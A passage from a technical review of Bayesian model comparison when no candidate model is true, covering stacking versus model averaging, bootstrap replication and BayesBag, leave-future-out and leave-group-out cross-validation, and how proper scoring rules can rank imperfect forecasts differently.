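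EGARCH ranks fourth by its own score but receives more weight than the Markov mixture, while the stochastic volatility model ranks third and receives none. Adding a model improves a pool if the ratio of the model's density to the pool's density, averaged over all observations, exceeds one. A model with a poor total log score can meet this condition if it does much better than the pool on some days. In the storm example, A has a lower total log score than B, but it gives the three passes twice the probability B does and the two failures a third of it. The average ratio is therefore 1.33, and adding A to B improves on B alone. The stochastic volatility model brings no improvement even when added to t-GARCH alone.

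The weights also do not measure how much each model contributes. Removing the Markov mixture does the most harm, even though it has the smallest positive weight, because the other models are poorer substitutes for it than for each other.

The best single model can receive no weight. In a two-day example from Geweke and Amisano, one model gives each day's outcome a density of 0.4. A second gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives 1.0 and 0.1. The first model has the highest score of the three, but an equal mixture of the other two gives 0.55 on both days, and giving the first model any weight would lower that density.

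A pool can predict better than each of its members and still predict much worse than the true model. Geweke and Amisano show this with a simulated series whose next value has mean 1 after a positive value and −1 after a negative one. Their two candidate models leave out this dependence, and each covers only one of the two means. The expected log score per observation is −1.974 for either candidate, −1.866 for the pool and −1.419 for the true model, so pooling closes only about a fifth of the gap between the candidates and the true model. A mixture model that estimates all its parameters together reaches −1.756. Geweke and Amisano prove that such a mixture, at its best parameter values, is always at least as good as the pool. Its poor results in the experiment of Yao and colleagues are therefore due to the difficulty of fitting it to at most 50 observations.

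### The case for model averaging

A common argument for BMA is that it gives the best expected log score. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities* repeats this claim in an application to extreme events, although *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) also computes stacking and pseudo-BMA weights. The claim follows because the log score is strictly proper, but the expectation is over BMA's own predictive distribution. BMA is therefore optimal for someone who believes one of the candidate models is true and accepts the priors.

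A better argument for BMA holds even when no model is true. With equal prior probabilities on K models, BMA gives the whole data set at least 1/K times the probability that the best model gives it. Its total log score, starting from the prior, therefore never falls more than log K behind that model's score, whatever process produced the data. For the two storm models, the gap is at most 0.69. But this guarantee compares BMA only with single models. Over 1,000 storms of which 60% pass, an equal mixture of A and B scores 81 more than B.

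In the discussion printed with Yao and colleagues' paper, Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West accept that BMA fails on such problems but ask whether stacking is really Bayesian. They prefer to treat the models' forecasts as data in a larger Bayesian model, which can estimate how the forecasts are biased and how they depend on one another. Yao and colleagues would also rather fit one larger model that contains the candidates, and recommend stacking when that model is too difficult to build.

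Robert Winkler and three co-authors object to averaging densities. In the normal example, the best mixture has a variance of 1.24, although the source and all the candidates have a variance of 1. Averaging the quantiles of the candidates with means 3 and 4, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reproduces the source exactly. This works so well because the source has the same shape as the candidates, but it shows that the best linear pool need not be the best combination.

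Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, applied stacking to the regression in which half the observations are identical. With 50 observations and polynomials up to degree 30, stacking followed the noise less than BMA did, but more than SafeBayes. Stacking caught up with SafeBayes at about 80 observations, and BMA did so at about 120. They kept only simulated data sets for which the LOO approximation appeared reliable, and acknowledge that this may have biased the result. They also accept that stacking should work well if the log score is what matters, but object when analysts then use the forecasts for something else, such as estimating the regression line.

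They suggest switching as an alternative closer to BMA. It averages over forecasters that follow one model up to some date and another afterwards, so a model with a poor early record can take over sooner. But like BMA, it eventually settles on a single nearest model when none is true.

### What stacking weights depend on

Stacking weights are not probabilities that the models are true, as Gronau and Wagenmakers' example with three coin models showed. If the list contains two copies of a model, the analyst can also split their combined weight between them in any way without changing the forecast.

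The weights can also be unstable. In the storm example, four passes instead of three would raise the weight on A from 0.5 to 1, and two passes would lower it to 0. Even with 100 storms, the standard error of that weight is about 0.12. Yao and colleagues found that their LOO approximation was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, which makes the weights even less reliable in those cases.

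Stacking also assumes that the observed data represent future data. Philip Dawid objects in the same discussion that cross-validation has little theoretical foundation and does not extend easily beyond independent observations. Stacking can combine only the candidate models it is given, and Iacopini and Tonellato, in *Contributed Discussion*, attribute a poor stacked fit in their example to the candidates rather than to stacking.

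Recent work mostly applies these arguments to new kinds of model. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses stacking to combine statistical models written by a language model, since nothing suggests that any of them is true. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) extends stacking to penalised regressions for air-pollution research.

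*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* tested the effect of leaving the true model out of the candidate models. Across 50 simulated data sets, predictions varied more without it, but errors and interval widths were broadly similar. The misspecification was mild, because the candidates lacked only the true parameter values.

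## Published analyses repeated on resampled data

In a published analysis, unlike a simulation, nobody knows the source, but a researcher can still ask whether the conclusion would survive a new data set of the same kind. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, makes such data sets out of the observed one:

1. Draw n observations at random from the n in the data, putting each one back before the next draw.
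2. Compute the posterior model probabilities for this resample.
3. Repeat many times and count how often each model wins.

A resample contains about 63% of the original observations on average, some of them more than once.

### What a change of winner shows

Resampling uses the observed data in place of the source, as cross-validation does, so no candidate has to be true. If the winner changes often between resamples, the ranking depends on which observations happened to be collected. For the fair coin that gave 480 heads in 1,000 tosses, about 10% of resamples favor the candidate 0.6 over 0.4, although the odds from the original data are 11 million to 1 in favor of 0.4.

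We learn less when the same model wins every resample than when the winner changes. If the only candidates for a fair coin's probability of heads were 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.2 would win almost every resample and still be a terrible model. Resampling also cannot add kinds of observation that are missing from the data, so every resample of 100 white swans is entirely white. A change of winner between resamples counts against a posterior probability only when nobody is certain that one of the candidates is true.

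Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) explain in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* how a resample differs from a fresh data set. The observed mean differs from the true mean by sampling error, and the mean of a resample differs from the observed mean by a second error of similar size. A test statistic computed on resamples therefore has twice its usual variance around the true value, and a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 17%.

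Resampling with replacement favours complicated models. Adding a useless parameter raises twice the log likelihood by an average of 1 in the original data, but by 2 in a resample. AIC therefore includes the parameter in 32% of resamples, compared with 16% of fresh data sets. With 100 observations, BIC includes it in 13% of resamples and 3% of fresh data sets. Janitza and colleagues describe a correction by Steck and Jaakkola, which subtracts half the number of parameters from the log likelihood of each resample. They also discuss drawing smaller samples without replacement, which avoids duplicates.

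### Nine economic models and 25 brains

Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data of two published analyses. The first compared nine macroeconomic models, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. Economic observations depend on those close to them in time, so the team resampled blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones. Only 35% of 1,000 resamples gave conclusive support to any model, and five different models received it.

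A model with a probability of 0.99 leads all the other models together by only 4.6 on the log scale, and noise with a standard deviation of a few units can erase that lead. The exact percentage may be somewhat off, because joining blocks breaks the dependence where they meet, and models of change over time may be sensitive to this. These breaks are less likely to explain why five different models won.

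The second analysis used brain imaging from 25 people to infer where a signal enters a network of brain regions. One answer was nearly certain given the original data, but in some of the 10,000 resamples the opposite answer was about as certain. With so few people, a handful can decide the result, and each person has a 36% chance of being left out of a given resample.

These two examples show that overconfidence occurs outside artificial cases such as the coin. They were chosen to document overconfidence, so they are not evidence of how common it is.

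### The variance of the log Bayes factor

To find out what makes model probabilities so changeable, Oelrich and colleagues derived the mean and variance of the log Bayes factor in linear regression with a known noise variance. The formula is simplest when both models assume the same noise variance σ² and have very weak priors on their coefficients. Apart from a constant, the log Bayes factor is then the difference between the models' sums of squared fitted values, divided by 2σ². If the real noise is normal with variance τ², the variance over data sets with the same inputs is

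Var(log BF) = (τ²/σ⁴) Σᵢ (μ₁ᵢ − μ₂ᵢ)² + (τ⁴/2σ⁴) (k₁ + k₂ − 2s)

Here μ₁ᵢ and μ₂ᵢ are the two models' best approximations to the true mean of observation i, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of coefficients. s measures how much their inputs overlap. If the inputs the models do not share are uncorrelated with all the others, s is the number of shared inputs.

The first term is large when the models approximate the truth differently. It grows with the number of observations and corresponds to the √n noise in the large-sample expansion. The second term comes from flexibility that the models do not share. Each model fits some of the noise, and if they fit different parts of it, their scores vary separately. Both terms grow when the models understate the noise, and the second grows with the square of τ²/σ².

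Suppose there are 100 observations and each model has ten inputs. In the first row below, the models share no inputs, the mean squared difference between their approximations is 0.1, and both assume the correct noise variance of 1. The other rows change one condition each. The last column gives the approximate share of data sets in which the odds favor either model by more than 100 to 1, if the log Bayes factor averages zero.

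| Condition | First term | Second term | Standard deviation | Odds beyond 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Eight of the ten inputs shared | 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Identical approximations | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 15% |
| True noise variance of 4 | 40 | 160 | 14.1 | 74% |

Understating the noise does the most damage here.

The formula also shows why this noise is less dangerous when one of the candidates is true. If we ignore flexibility and model 1 is correct, including its noise variance, the log Bayes factor has variance S/σ² and an average of S/(2σ²) in favour of model 1, where S is the sum of squared differences in the first term. A standard deviation of 5 therefore implies an average lead of 12.5 for the true model. When both models are false, the average lead can be zero however large the noise is.

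### Averaging over the resamples

The remedy for near-ties that Huggins and Miller propose uses the same kind of resamples. It averages the posterior probabilities over B of them, each with m observations:

bagged probability of M = (1/B) Σ_b p(M | resample b)

In 2002 and 2003, researchers working on evolutionary trees suggested repeating a Bayesian analysis on bootstrap samples of the data and averaging the results. Peter Bühlmann named this method BayesBag in 2014, after "bagging", Leo Breiman's term for averaging over bootstrap samples. It needs no new software, since each repetition is an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

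To see what the average does, let L be the log Bayes factor for model 1 in the original data, and let σ now be the standard deviation of the difference in log score at one observation. In a resample of m observations, the log Bayes factor averages about (m/n)L, with a standard deviation of √m σ. In large samples almost every resample gives model 1 a probability near 0 or near 1, so the average is close to the share of resamples that model 1 wins:

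bagged probability ≈ Φ( √(m/n) × L/(√n σ) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If m = n and the models have no free parameters, this is the same probability that an analyst would compute from the LOO difference and its standard error. For the coin it is about 90%.

Huggins and Miller's theorem describes how the bagged probability varies across data sets when two models are equally wrong but make different predictions. The ordinary posterior probability then jumps to 0 or 1. With m = n, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because L/(√n σ) is standard normal. If m becomes a vanishing fraction of n but still grows faster than √n, the bagged probability settles at 1/2. This value does not come from the prior, since the result holds for any prior that gives both models positive probability.

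The proof assumes independent observations. It covers near-ties for models without free parameters, and exact ties for models that have them.

A uniform spread is an improvement, but it still allows misleading results: a bagged probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 occurs in a fifth of all tied data sets. Smaller resamples reduce that risk and also weaken the support for a model that really is better. The theorem's formulas give these figures for 1,000 observations:

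| Method | Exact tie: data sets with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 | One model nearer by two standard deviations of the noise: its median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | nearly all | nearly 1 |
| Bagged, m = 1,000 | 20% | 0.98 |
| Bagged, m = 708 (n to the power 0.95) | 13% | 0.95 |
| Bagged, m = 178 (n to the power 0.75) | 0.2% | 0.80 |

In the situation of the last column, the ordinary posterior still favours the worse model with near certainty in 2.3% of data sets. With m = n, the bagged probability of the better model falls below 0.1 in only about 0.05% of them. (The paper's text puts this at fewer than 7 in 100,000, but its own formula gives about 5 in 10,000.)

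### How large the resamples should be

Huggins and Miller recommend a resample size of m = n^0.95 as a default, and n^0.75 if the models are clearly misspecified and there is plenty of data. Under the default, m/n falls very slowly as n grows, and resamples from a million observations would still be half the size of the data. About 100 resamples were enough in all their applications with m = n. More may be needed when m is smaller, since every observation should appear in at least one resample. With 10,000 observations and m = 1,000, their bound implies that 123 resamples are enough to make this 95% certain.

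They also offer a check for misspecification. The analyst takes a model broad enough to be correct if any candidate is, such as the regression with all the inputs, and computes the variance of a parameter under the ordinary posterior, v, and under the bagged one with m = n, v*. The mismatch index is

1 − 2v/v*

If the model is correct, resampling adds as much variance as the posterior already had, so v* = 2v and the index is zero. For the earlier model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, v is 1/n and v* is 5/n, so the index is 0.6. They suggest a cutoff of 0.3 for using the smaller resamples, unless the candidates have too many parameters for the amount of data. The index is undefined if v* is smaller than v, which can indicate severe misspecification, a small sample, or a posterior with several peaks.

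### Choosing inputs for a regression

In their simulations, Huggins and Miller generated ten strongly correlated inputs and an outcome that depended on the cube of the fifth. The candidates were linear regressions with at most two inputs, so all were wrong. Two tied as nearest to the source, one with inputs 2 and 3 and the other with inputs 7 and 8, even though neither included input 5. The model with inputs 4 and 5 and the one with inputs 5 and 6 were slightly further away.

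As the sample size grew to 50,000 observations, the ordinary posterior came to concentrate on one of the tied pairs. Across the 50 data sets at each size, it favored each pair about equally often. The bagged posterior with m = n or n^0.95 spread its probability over the four tied inputs, in proportions that varied widely between data sets. With smaller resamples it was much more stable and gave more weight to inputs 4, 5 and 6. That result looks better to someone searching for the real cause, but the method cannot identify which input is causal and only avoids discarding models that predict almost as well.

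They then used four real data sets, on Californian housing, Boston housing, diabetes and residential buildings. They split each into three or five separate parts and compared the probability that each input belongs in the model. This test is stricter than resampling because the parts share no observations. Bagging generally made the probabilities differ less between parts and brought them closer to those from the full data. The mismatch index was 1.00 for the Californian data and 0.62 for Boston, but only 0.03 for diabetes. The comparison measured agreement and did not score predictions of new data.

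### Whale family trees

Huggins and Miller also built evolutionary trees from 10,605 positions of mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They used four models of how DNA changes and a fifth that works with the corresponding amino acids. For each analysis they found the set of trees that holds 99% of the posterior probability, then measured how much probability two analyses shared. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals for the error from using only 100 resamples.

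| Comparison | Ordinary posterior | Bagged, m = n |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest and most flexible DNA models | 0% | 39–52% |
| Simplest DNA model and amino-acid model | 0% | 3–8% |
| Second DNA model (HKY) and amino-acid model | 56% | 32–42% |
| Simplest DNA model, two halves of the data | 0% | 21–32% |
| Third DNA model (GTR), two halves of the data | 38% | 36–44% |
| Amino-acid model, two halves of the data | 0% | 0.3–1.5% |

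Under the simplest model, the ordinary posteriors computed from different halves of the same sequences completely contradicted each other. Bagging removed most such contradictions, but it barely helped with the amino-acid model, and it reduced the overlap between posteriors in some cases where the ordinary ones already agreed.

Posteriors can agree simply because they spread their probability over a great many trees. The bagged posteriors of the four DNA models were still informative, since they gave between about a quarter and 70% of their probability to the two trees that held 99% of the ordinary posterior under the most flexible DNA model. These data don't show whether either tree is correct.

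### The cost when a candidate is true

When the simulated outcome was linear in its inputs, bagged and ordinary probabilities were similar as long as the resample size m was at least n^0.95. Smaller resamples pulled the bagged probabilities noticeably towards the prior.

The earlier zero-mean example illustrates the loss. With 100 measurements, the Bayes factor of about 10 gives the zero-mean model a posterior probability of 0.91. Bagging with m = n lowers this to about 0.84, because the resample averages scatter around zero and some of them make the extra parameter look useful.

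Bagging also leaves the Bayes factor's sensitivity to priors in place, because a very wide prior lowers the marginal likelihood in every resample.

### Faster versions and other ways to replicate

A hundred resamples take about a hundred times the computation. In 2021, Spencer and Miller, in *Fast approximate BayesBag model selection via Taylor expansions*, proposed a shortcut that uses only the original fit. A resample amounts to giving each observation a weight wᵢ, the number of times it was drawn. The log marginal likelihood is a smooth function of these weights, and its derivatives at wᵢ = 1 are posterior means and covariances of the log likelihoods. To second order, a resample therefore changes it by

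E_post[ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) log p(yᵢ | θ) ] + ½ var_post[ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) log p(yᵢ | θ) ]

The approximation was accurate in three simulated regressions with 1,000 observations each, including one with heavy-tailed noise and one with 1% of the outcomes corrupted. A few resamples in the heavy-tailed case gave values too low, though comparing the first-order and second-order results could identify most of them. The approximation can fail if the original computation never visits an improbable model, because that model's estimated probability is then zero and stays zero in every resample.

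Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner (2022), in *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison*, also ask whether a model probability would replicate, but they simulate new data sets from the candidates instead of resampling the observed one. They learn how the posterior probabilities vary when each candidate is true, then average these distributions, weighted by the observed model probabilities. Their consistency proof assumes that one candidate is true, which matters in the coin example. When 1,000 tosses are simulated from either 0.4 or 0.6, the right candidate wins practically every time. The method would therefore predict that the result in favour of 0.4 will replicate, but that result reverses in one resample in ten.

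Bagging is still difficult to apply to time series. Huggins and Miller suggest resampling blocks, as in the macroeconomic example, but have no theory for that case.

### What a bagged probability means

*Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) justifies bagged posteriors without assuming that any model is true. If an analyst knew the distribution of the data but had not seen any data, then under a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey they would average the posterior over all the data sets that this distribution could produce. Replacing the unknown distribution with the observed data gives the bagged posterior with m = n, where each resample is as large as the original data set. The argument does not justify the smaller resamples that Huggins and Miller recommend for choosing models, so the support for those comes from the theorem and the experiments.

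They also propose a standard of reproducibility, which is that two valid 95% intervals from independent data sets must overlap at least 90.25% of the time, whatever quantity they are meant to contain. For a normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the real one is 5, their formula shows that ordinary posterior intervals overlap only 42% of the time, while bagged ones overlap over 99% of the time. They acknowledge that the standard is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always reported the same interval would meet it. By the same reasoning, a method that always gave every model equal probability would be perfectly reproducible but useless for comparing models.

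Later work has mostly been about parameters. Bagging adds sampling variance to the posterior's own variance. In the example with a true variance of 4, the bagged posterior has variance 5/n and the ordinary posterior has variance 1/n, while the correct value is 4/n. *Variational bagging* (2025) therefore calls the bagged posterior conservative, and *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) describes it as better than the usual posterior but "still not efficient". *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) applies bagging to posteriors built from forecasts of future data, with less extra computation.

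Some statisticians doubt that a more stable model probability is worth having. In a 2024 blog discussion of the paper by Oelrich and colleagues, a reader found it paradoxical to compute the probability that a model is correct when every model on the list is known to be wrong. Andrew Gelman agreed, writing that he was "almost never interested" in such probabilities, but he saw a use for averaging flawed models to make predictions. He thought stacking seemed to work much better for this than Bayesian model averaging. He also pointed to an unsolved problem: statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, yet a list of models can always form part of a larger continuous model.

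## Forecasts of ordered and grouped data, and the choice of score

Resampling single observations breaks up a time series. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) has a related problem because it predicts each day partly from data from later days, which a real forecaster doesn't have. A true model with known parameters has the best expected score whether the task is to fill a gap in the series or to forecast. But a false model can be good at one task and bad at the other, so the ranking of the models can depend on the task, and it can also depend on the choice of score.

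### Predicting a day from later days

Suppose each value in a long series is 0.9 times the previous value plus standard normal noise. Two candidate models have this form, but with different fixed numbers. Model A has a coefficient of 0.6 and a noise variance of 1, and model B has a coefficient of 0.9 and a noise variance of 2. Their average log scores per observation are:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
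|---|---|---|
| Predict a value from all the others (LOO) | −1.18 | −1.22 |
| Predict the next value from the past | −1.66 | −1.52 |

Over 100 observations, model A beats B by about 4 under LOO, but B beats A by 14 in forecasting. A underestimates how much of each value carries over to the next. This hardly matters when the values on both sides are available, since A's errors then have a variance of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the best possible prediction. When only past values are available, the variance is 1.47 instead of 1.

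*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) shows that LOO does not measure how well a model forecasts one to ten steps ahead, using a simulated series of the same kind with 2,000 observations and a little measurement error. Ten steps ahead, even the best possible forecast has an error variance of about 4.6. The paper proposes leaving out a group of neighbouring observations along with the one to be predicted, though the groups that imitate forecasting in this model may not do so in others.

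Astronomers face the same problem when they look for planets in repeated measurements of a star's velocity. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Radial Velocity Analysis Using Leave-one-out Cross-validation* (2026) warns that LOO is less sensitive to slow variation for such data, and recommends leaving out future observations or whole blocks of time to test slowly varying parts of a model. LOO is still suitable if the purpose is to fill gaps in a record.

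### Leave-future-out validation

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a method that uses only the past:

1. Choose a minimum number of observations, L, that the model needs before it can make reasonable forecasts.
2. Fit the model to the first L observations and record the log score of its forecast for the next one.
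3. Add that observation to the data, refit the model and forecast the one after it.
4. Continue to the end of the series and add up the scores.

For one-step forecasts of a series with n observations, the total is

LFO = Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ), summed from i = L to n − 1

To forecast M steps ahead, the analyst replaces yᵢ₊₁ with the next M observations and scores them jointly.

Refitting the model at every step is slow. Bürkner and colleagues therefore reweight the posterior draws from an earlier fit to take account of the new observations, and refit only when a diagnostic indicates that the weights have become unreliable. They tested this on six types of simulated series with 200 observations each. The approximation was very close to the exact value and required refitting at no more than 3% of the observations. They also applied it to two real series:

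| Series | Exact leave-future-out | Approximation | LOO | Refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level of Lake Huron, 1875–1972 | −93.48 | −93.62 | −88.9 | 3 in 78 forecasts |
| Date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, 801–2015 | −2345.7 | −2344.9 | −2340.3 | 6 in 727 forecasts |

LOO was too optimistic by about 5 in both cases. It was also too optimistic in the simulations for every type of series except a constant one, and especially for series with a trend. The fitted model in the simulations always had the true form, so misspecification did not cause that optimism.

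These results concern one model at a time, so they do not show that LOO chooses the wrong model. If LOO overstated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But in the example with models A and B, it overstates A's score by 0.47 per observation and B's by only 0.30.

Scores for forecasts further ahead are harder to approximate. For four-step forecasts of the Lake Huron data, the exact score was −411.41 and the approximation −412.78. Successive four-step forecasts overlap, so the usual standard error does not apply. Bürkner and colleagues suggest computing the standard error from every fourth forecast, and leave a fuller study of the uncertainty to later work.

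If L is zero, the leave-future-out score is the log marginal likelihood. A larger L leaves the forecasts of the first L observations out of the score, but as with the Bayes factor, a model can still have the higher score because of its earlier forecasts after another model has begun to forecast better. With exchangeable data, Fong and Holmes could average the score over many orders of the observations. A time series has only one meaningful order, so its score depends on a single sequence of forecasts.

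Applied work has begun to use leave-future-out scores. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025), for instance, uses them to compare models of crop yields because LOO ignores the order of the years.

### Known groups and new groups

Grouped data also require a choice about what to predict. A model of exam results can predict the result of another pupil at a school already in the data, or of a pupil at a new school. Leaving out single pupils tests the first kind of prediction, and leaving out whole schools tests the second.

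When the analyst leaves out a whole group g, the other groups provide no direct information about its own parameters b_g, such as the school's average. The model must average over what it assumes about groups in general. Vehtari and Bockting write the forecast as

p(y_g | y₋g) = ∫ p(y_g | φ) p(φ | y₋g) dφ, where p(y_g | φ) = ∫ p(y_g | b_g, φ) p(b_g | φ) db_g

and φ stands for the parameters that all groups share.

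Suppose results vary between pupils of the same school with a standard deviation of 1, and school averages also vary with a standard deviation of 1. Model A is right about the variation within schools but assumes a standard deviation of 3 between them. Model B is right about the variation between schools but assumes 1.2 within them. If both models use the correct overall mean, and the known schools have enough pupils to settle their averages, the expected leads in log score are:

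| What the models predict | Better model | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| One more pupil at a known school | A | 0.03 |
| One pupil at a new school | B | 0.40 |
| All 10 pupils at a new school, jointly | B | 0.35 |
| All 50 pupils at a new school, jointly | A | 0.80 |

A scores better in the last row because a joint score is equivalent to predicting the pupils one after another and learning from each. The first few results reveal the school's average, so the remaining pupils are in effect pupils at a known school, whom A predicts slightly better. With 50 pupils, these small gains outweigh A's poor start. *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (2025) points out that analysts can compute score differences jointly or observation by observation. Here, someone who will see only one pupil from each new school should choose B, however large the schools are.

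Software often makes this choice for the user. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018) report in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* that users of BUGS, JAGS and Stan typically obtain criteria for known groups, and users of blavaan and Mplus obtain criteria for new ones. In their first example, they compared nine models of 295 Dutch students' scores on three parts of an aptitude test. Each student is a group, and the student's three scores are the observations. The models differed in how many parameters could vary with ethnicity and experimental condition. Two of the more restrictive models had the worst DICs of the nine for predicting the same students and the best for predicting new ones.

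The change of target may not explain the whole reversal. DIC's penalty is unreliable when every additional student adds a parameter, as happens in the version for known students. That version also varied much more between repeated runs. But a different model still scored best under each version when Merkle and colleagues greatly reduced this variation by using more informative priors.

In the second example, 316 people answered 24 questions about verbal aggression. The criteria for predicting new people's answers clearly showed that models without a measure of each person's general tendency to anger did worse. The criteria for people already in the data were too noisy to distinguish the five models.

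WAIC for known groups also stops approximating LOO when each group has only one observation. Merkle and colleagues showed this with a well-known study of coaching at eight schools, after multiplying the results by four. On a scale where lower is better, LOO was 86.0, WAIC for new schools was 85.5, and WAIC for known schools was 68.7.

They recommend criteria for new groups as the default in psychology, where researchers usually want conclusions that hold beyond the people they tested. A school that wants to predict its own pupils' next results needs criteria for new data from existing groups.

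Forecasters who fit one model to many time series face the same decision. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes two tests. One withholds the last observations of every series. The other also keeps some series out of the training data entirely, to imitate new series that appear after the model is fitted.

### When the future differs from the past

As the swan example showed, LOO relies on the observed data to represent future data. If the mix of cases changes, the ranking of the models may change too. Suppose the storm curve leads the straight line by 0.1 per storm in summer and trails it by 0.3 in winter. If 90% of the recorded storms occurred in summer, the curve leads by 0.06 per storm. If half of future storms occur in winter, the line will lead by 0.10.

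An analyst who expects this change can reweight the differences at individual observations to match the future mix. Vehtari and colleagues compare such assumptions about the future to poststratification, in which pollsters adjust a sample to match the population. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of storm that has never occurred.

Leave-future-out validation gives some protection, because a model that adapted badly to past changes will score poorly. But it adds up scores over the whole series. Kyoto's cherry trees blossomed at fairly stable dates for centuries and have blossomed much earlier in recent years, so most of the 727 forecasts test how well the model predicts blossom dates in a stable climate. An analyst who cares about the next few decades could give more weight to recent forecasts, but this would make the comparison noisier.

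Clarke and Yao give computer traffic and online sales as examples of data streams that may have no stable source. When a stream has no stable source, a model's good record is a reason to keep using it, but no theorem connects that record to the model's next forecast.

### When proper scores disagree

So far this report has used only the log score to evaluate predictions. The choice of score matters less if one of the forecasts is the true distribution, because every strictly proper score ranks that forecast first in expectation. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the choice of proper score.

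Suppose the true probability that a storm passes the danger threshold is 0.10, and two models give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25. The squared-error score, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the storm passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. A model's expected score exceeds that of the true probability by the squared difference between the model's probability and the true one.

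| Forecast | Expected log score (higher is better) | Excess squared-error loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | −0.325 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.398 | 0.0225 |
| 0.01 | −0.470 | 0.0081 |

Both scores rank the true forecast first, but the log score ranks a forecast of 0.25 above one of 0.01, and the squared-error score ranks them the other way round. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these rankings are based on expected scores.

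To see why, suppose a town can prevent all storm damage with a precaution that costs a fraction c of that damage. It should take the precaution if the chance of damage is above c. Towns with c between 0.01 and 0.10 will fail to protect themselves if they rely on the forecast of 0.01. The forecast of 0.25 leads those with c between 0.10 and 0.25 to spend too much on protection. If the values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost of these mistakes is half the excess squared-error loss, so 0.01 is the better forecast. The log score amounts to weighting each value of c by 1/(c(1 − c)). This gives much more weight to towns where the precaution costs little relative to the damage, and 0.25 is the better forecast for those towns.

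The same thing happens with forecasts of continuous quantities. The energy score has a parameter β that sets how heavily large errors count. In a constructed example in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one model scores best when β is below about 1, but the ranking changes at higher values.

Proper scores can agree on how to rank imperfect forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares hypothetical forecasters, some of whom have more information than others. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the cumulative forecast distribution with the outcome, both ranked them in the expected order. An improper score ranked a systematically pessimistic forecaster first.

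Even a proper score can mislead if the analyst summarises it badly. Researchers who compare models on many time series often rank the models on each series and average the ranks. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) shows that a misspecified model can then have a better average rank than the true one if the scores are skewed. In the storm example, if each series contributes five test storms, there is a 59% chance that none passes the threshold, and the forecast of 0.01 then scores better than the true forecast of 0.10. The forecast of 0.01 therefore scores better on most series, although its average score is worse. The paper recommends averaging scaled scores instead of ranks.

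### Outliers and the log score

Jewson explains that the log score has no lower limit, so removing one outlier or slightly altering the model's tails can greatly change conclusions based on the score.

Suppose one model forecasts a standard normal distribution and another forecasts a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. If the data are standard normal, the normal model leads by an average of 0.046 per observation. A single measurement of 6 gives the t model a lead of 12.2, which cancels the normal model's lead from about 260 ordinary observations.

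The CRPS is less sensitive to remote outcomes than the log score, because it grows only in proportion to their distance from the forecast. For the normal model, the CRPS rises from 5.4 for an outcome of 6 to 11.4 for an outcome of 12, while minus the log score rises from 18.9 to 72.9.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the outlier is. A typing error should not determine the choice between two models. But for an insurer, a loss to which a model gives almost no probability may be the most important observation in the data.

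### A score that ignores the scale of the prior

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, change the score to solve a different problem, the Bayes factor's dependence on vague priors. They use the Hyvärinen score, which for a single continuous observation y and a forecast density q is

H(y, q) = 2 (d²/dy²) log q(y) + [(d/dy) log q(y)]²

Lower values are better. The score is local in a wider sense than the log score, since it uses the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome. Multiplying q by a constant adds a constant to log q, which changes neither the slope nor the curvature. An improper prior leaves this multiplying constant undefined, so the score, unlike the Bayes factor, can still be used with such a prior.

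For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance v, the Hyvärinen score is [(y − μ)² − 2v]/v², where y is the observed value. Suppose a model assumes normal measurements with variance 1 and puts a normal prior centred on zero on their mean. If the first measurement is 1, increasing the prior variance from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the log score of the first forecast from −5.5 to −7.8, while the Hyvärinen score is practically zero in both cases.

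Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, add up this score over successive forecasts. They prove that, under strong conditions, the total eventually favours the model nearest to the source, even if every model is wrong. Nearness here is the average squared difference between the slope of the model's log density and the slope of the true log density, so the nearest model can differ from the one nearest in KL divergence.

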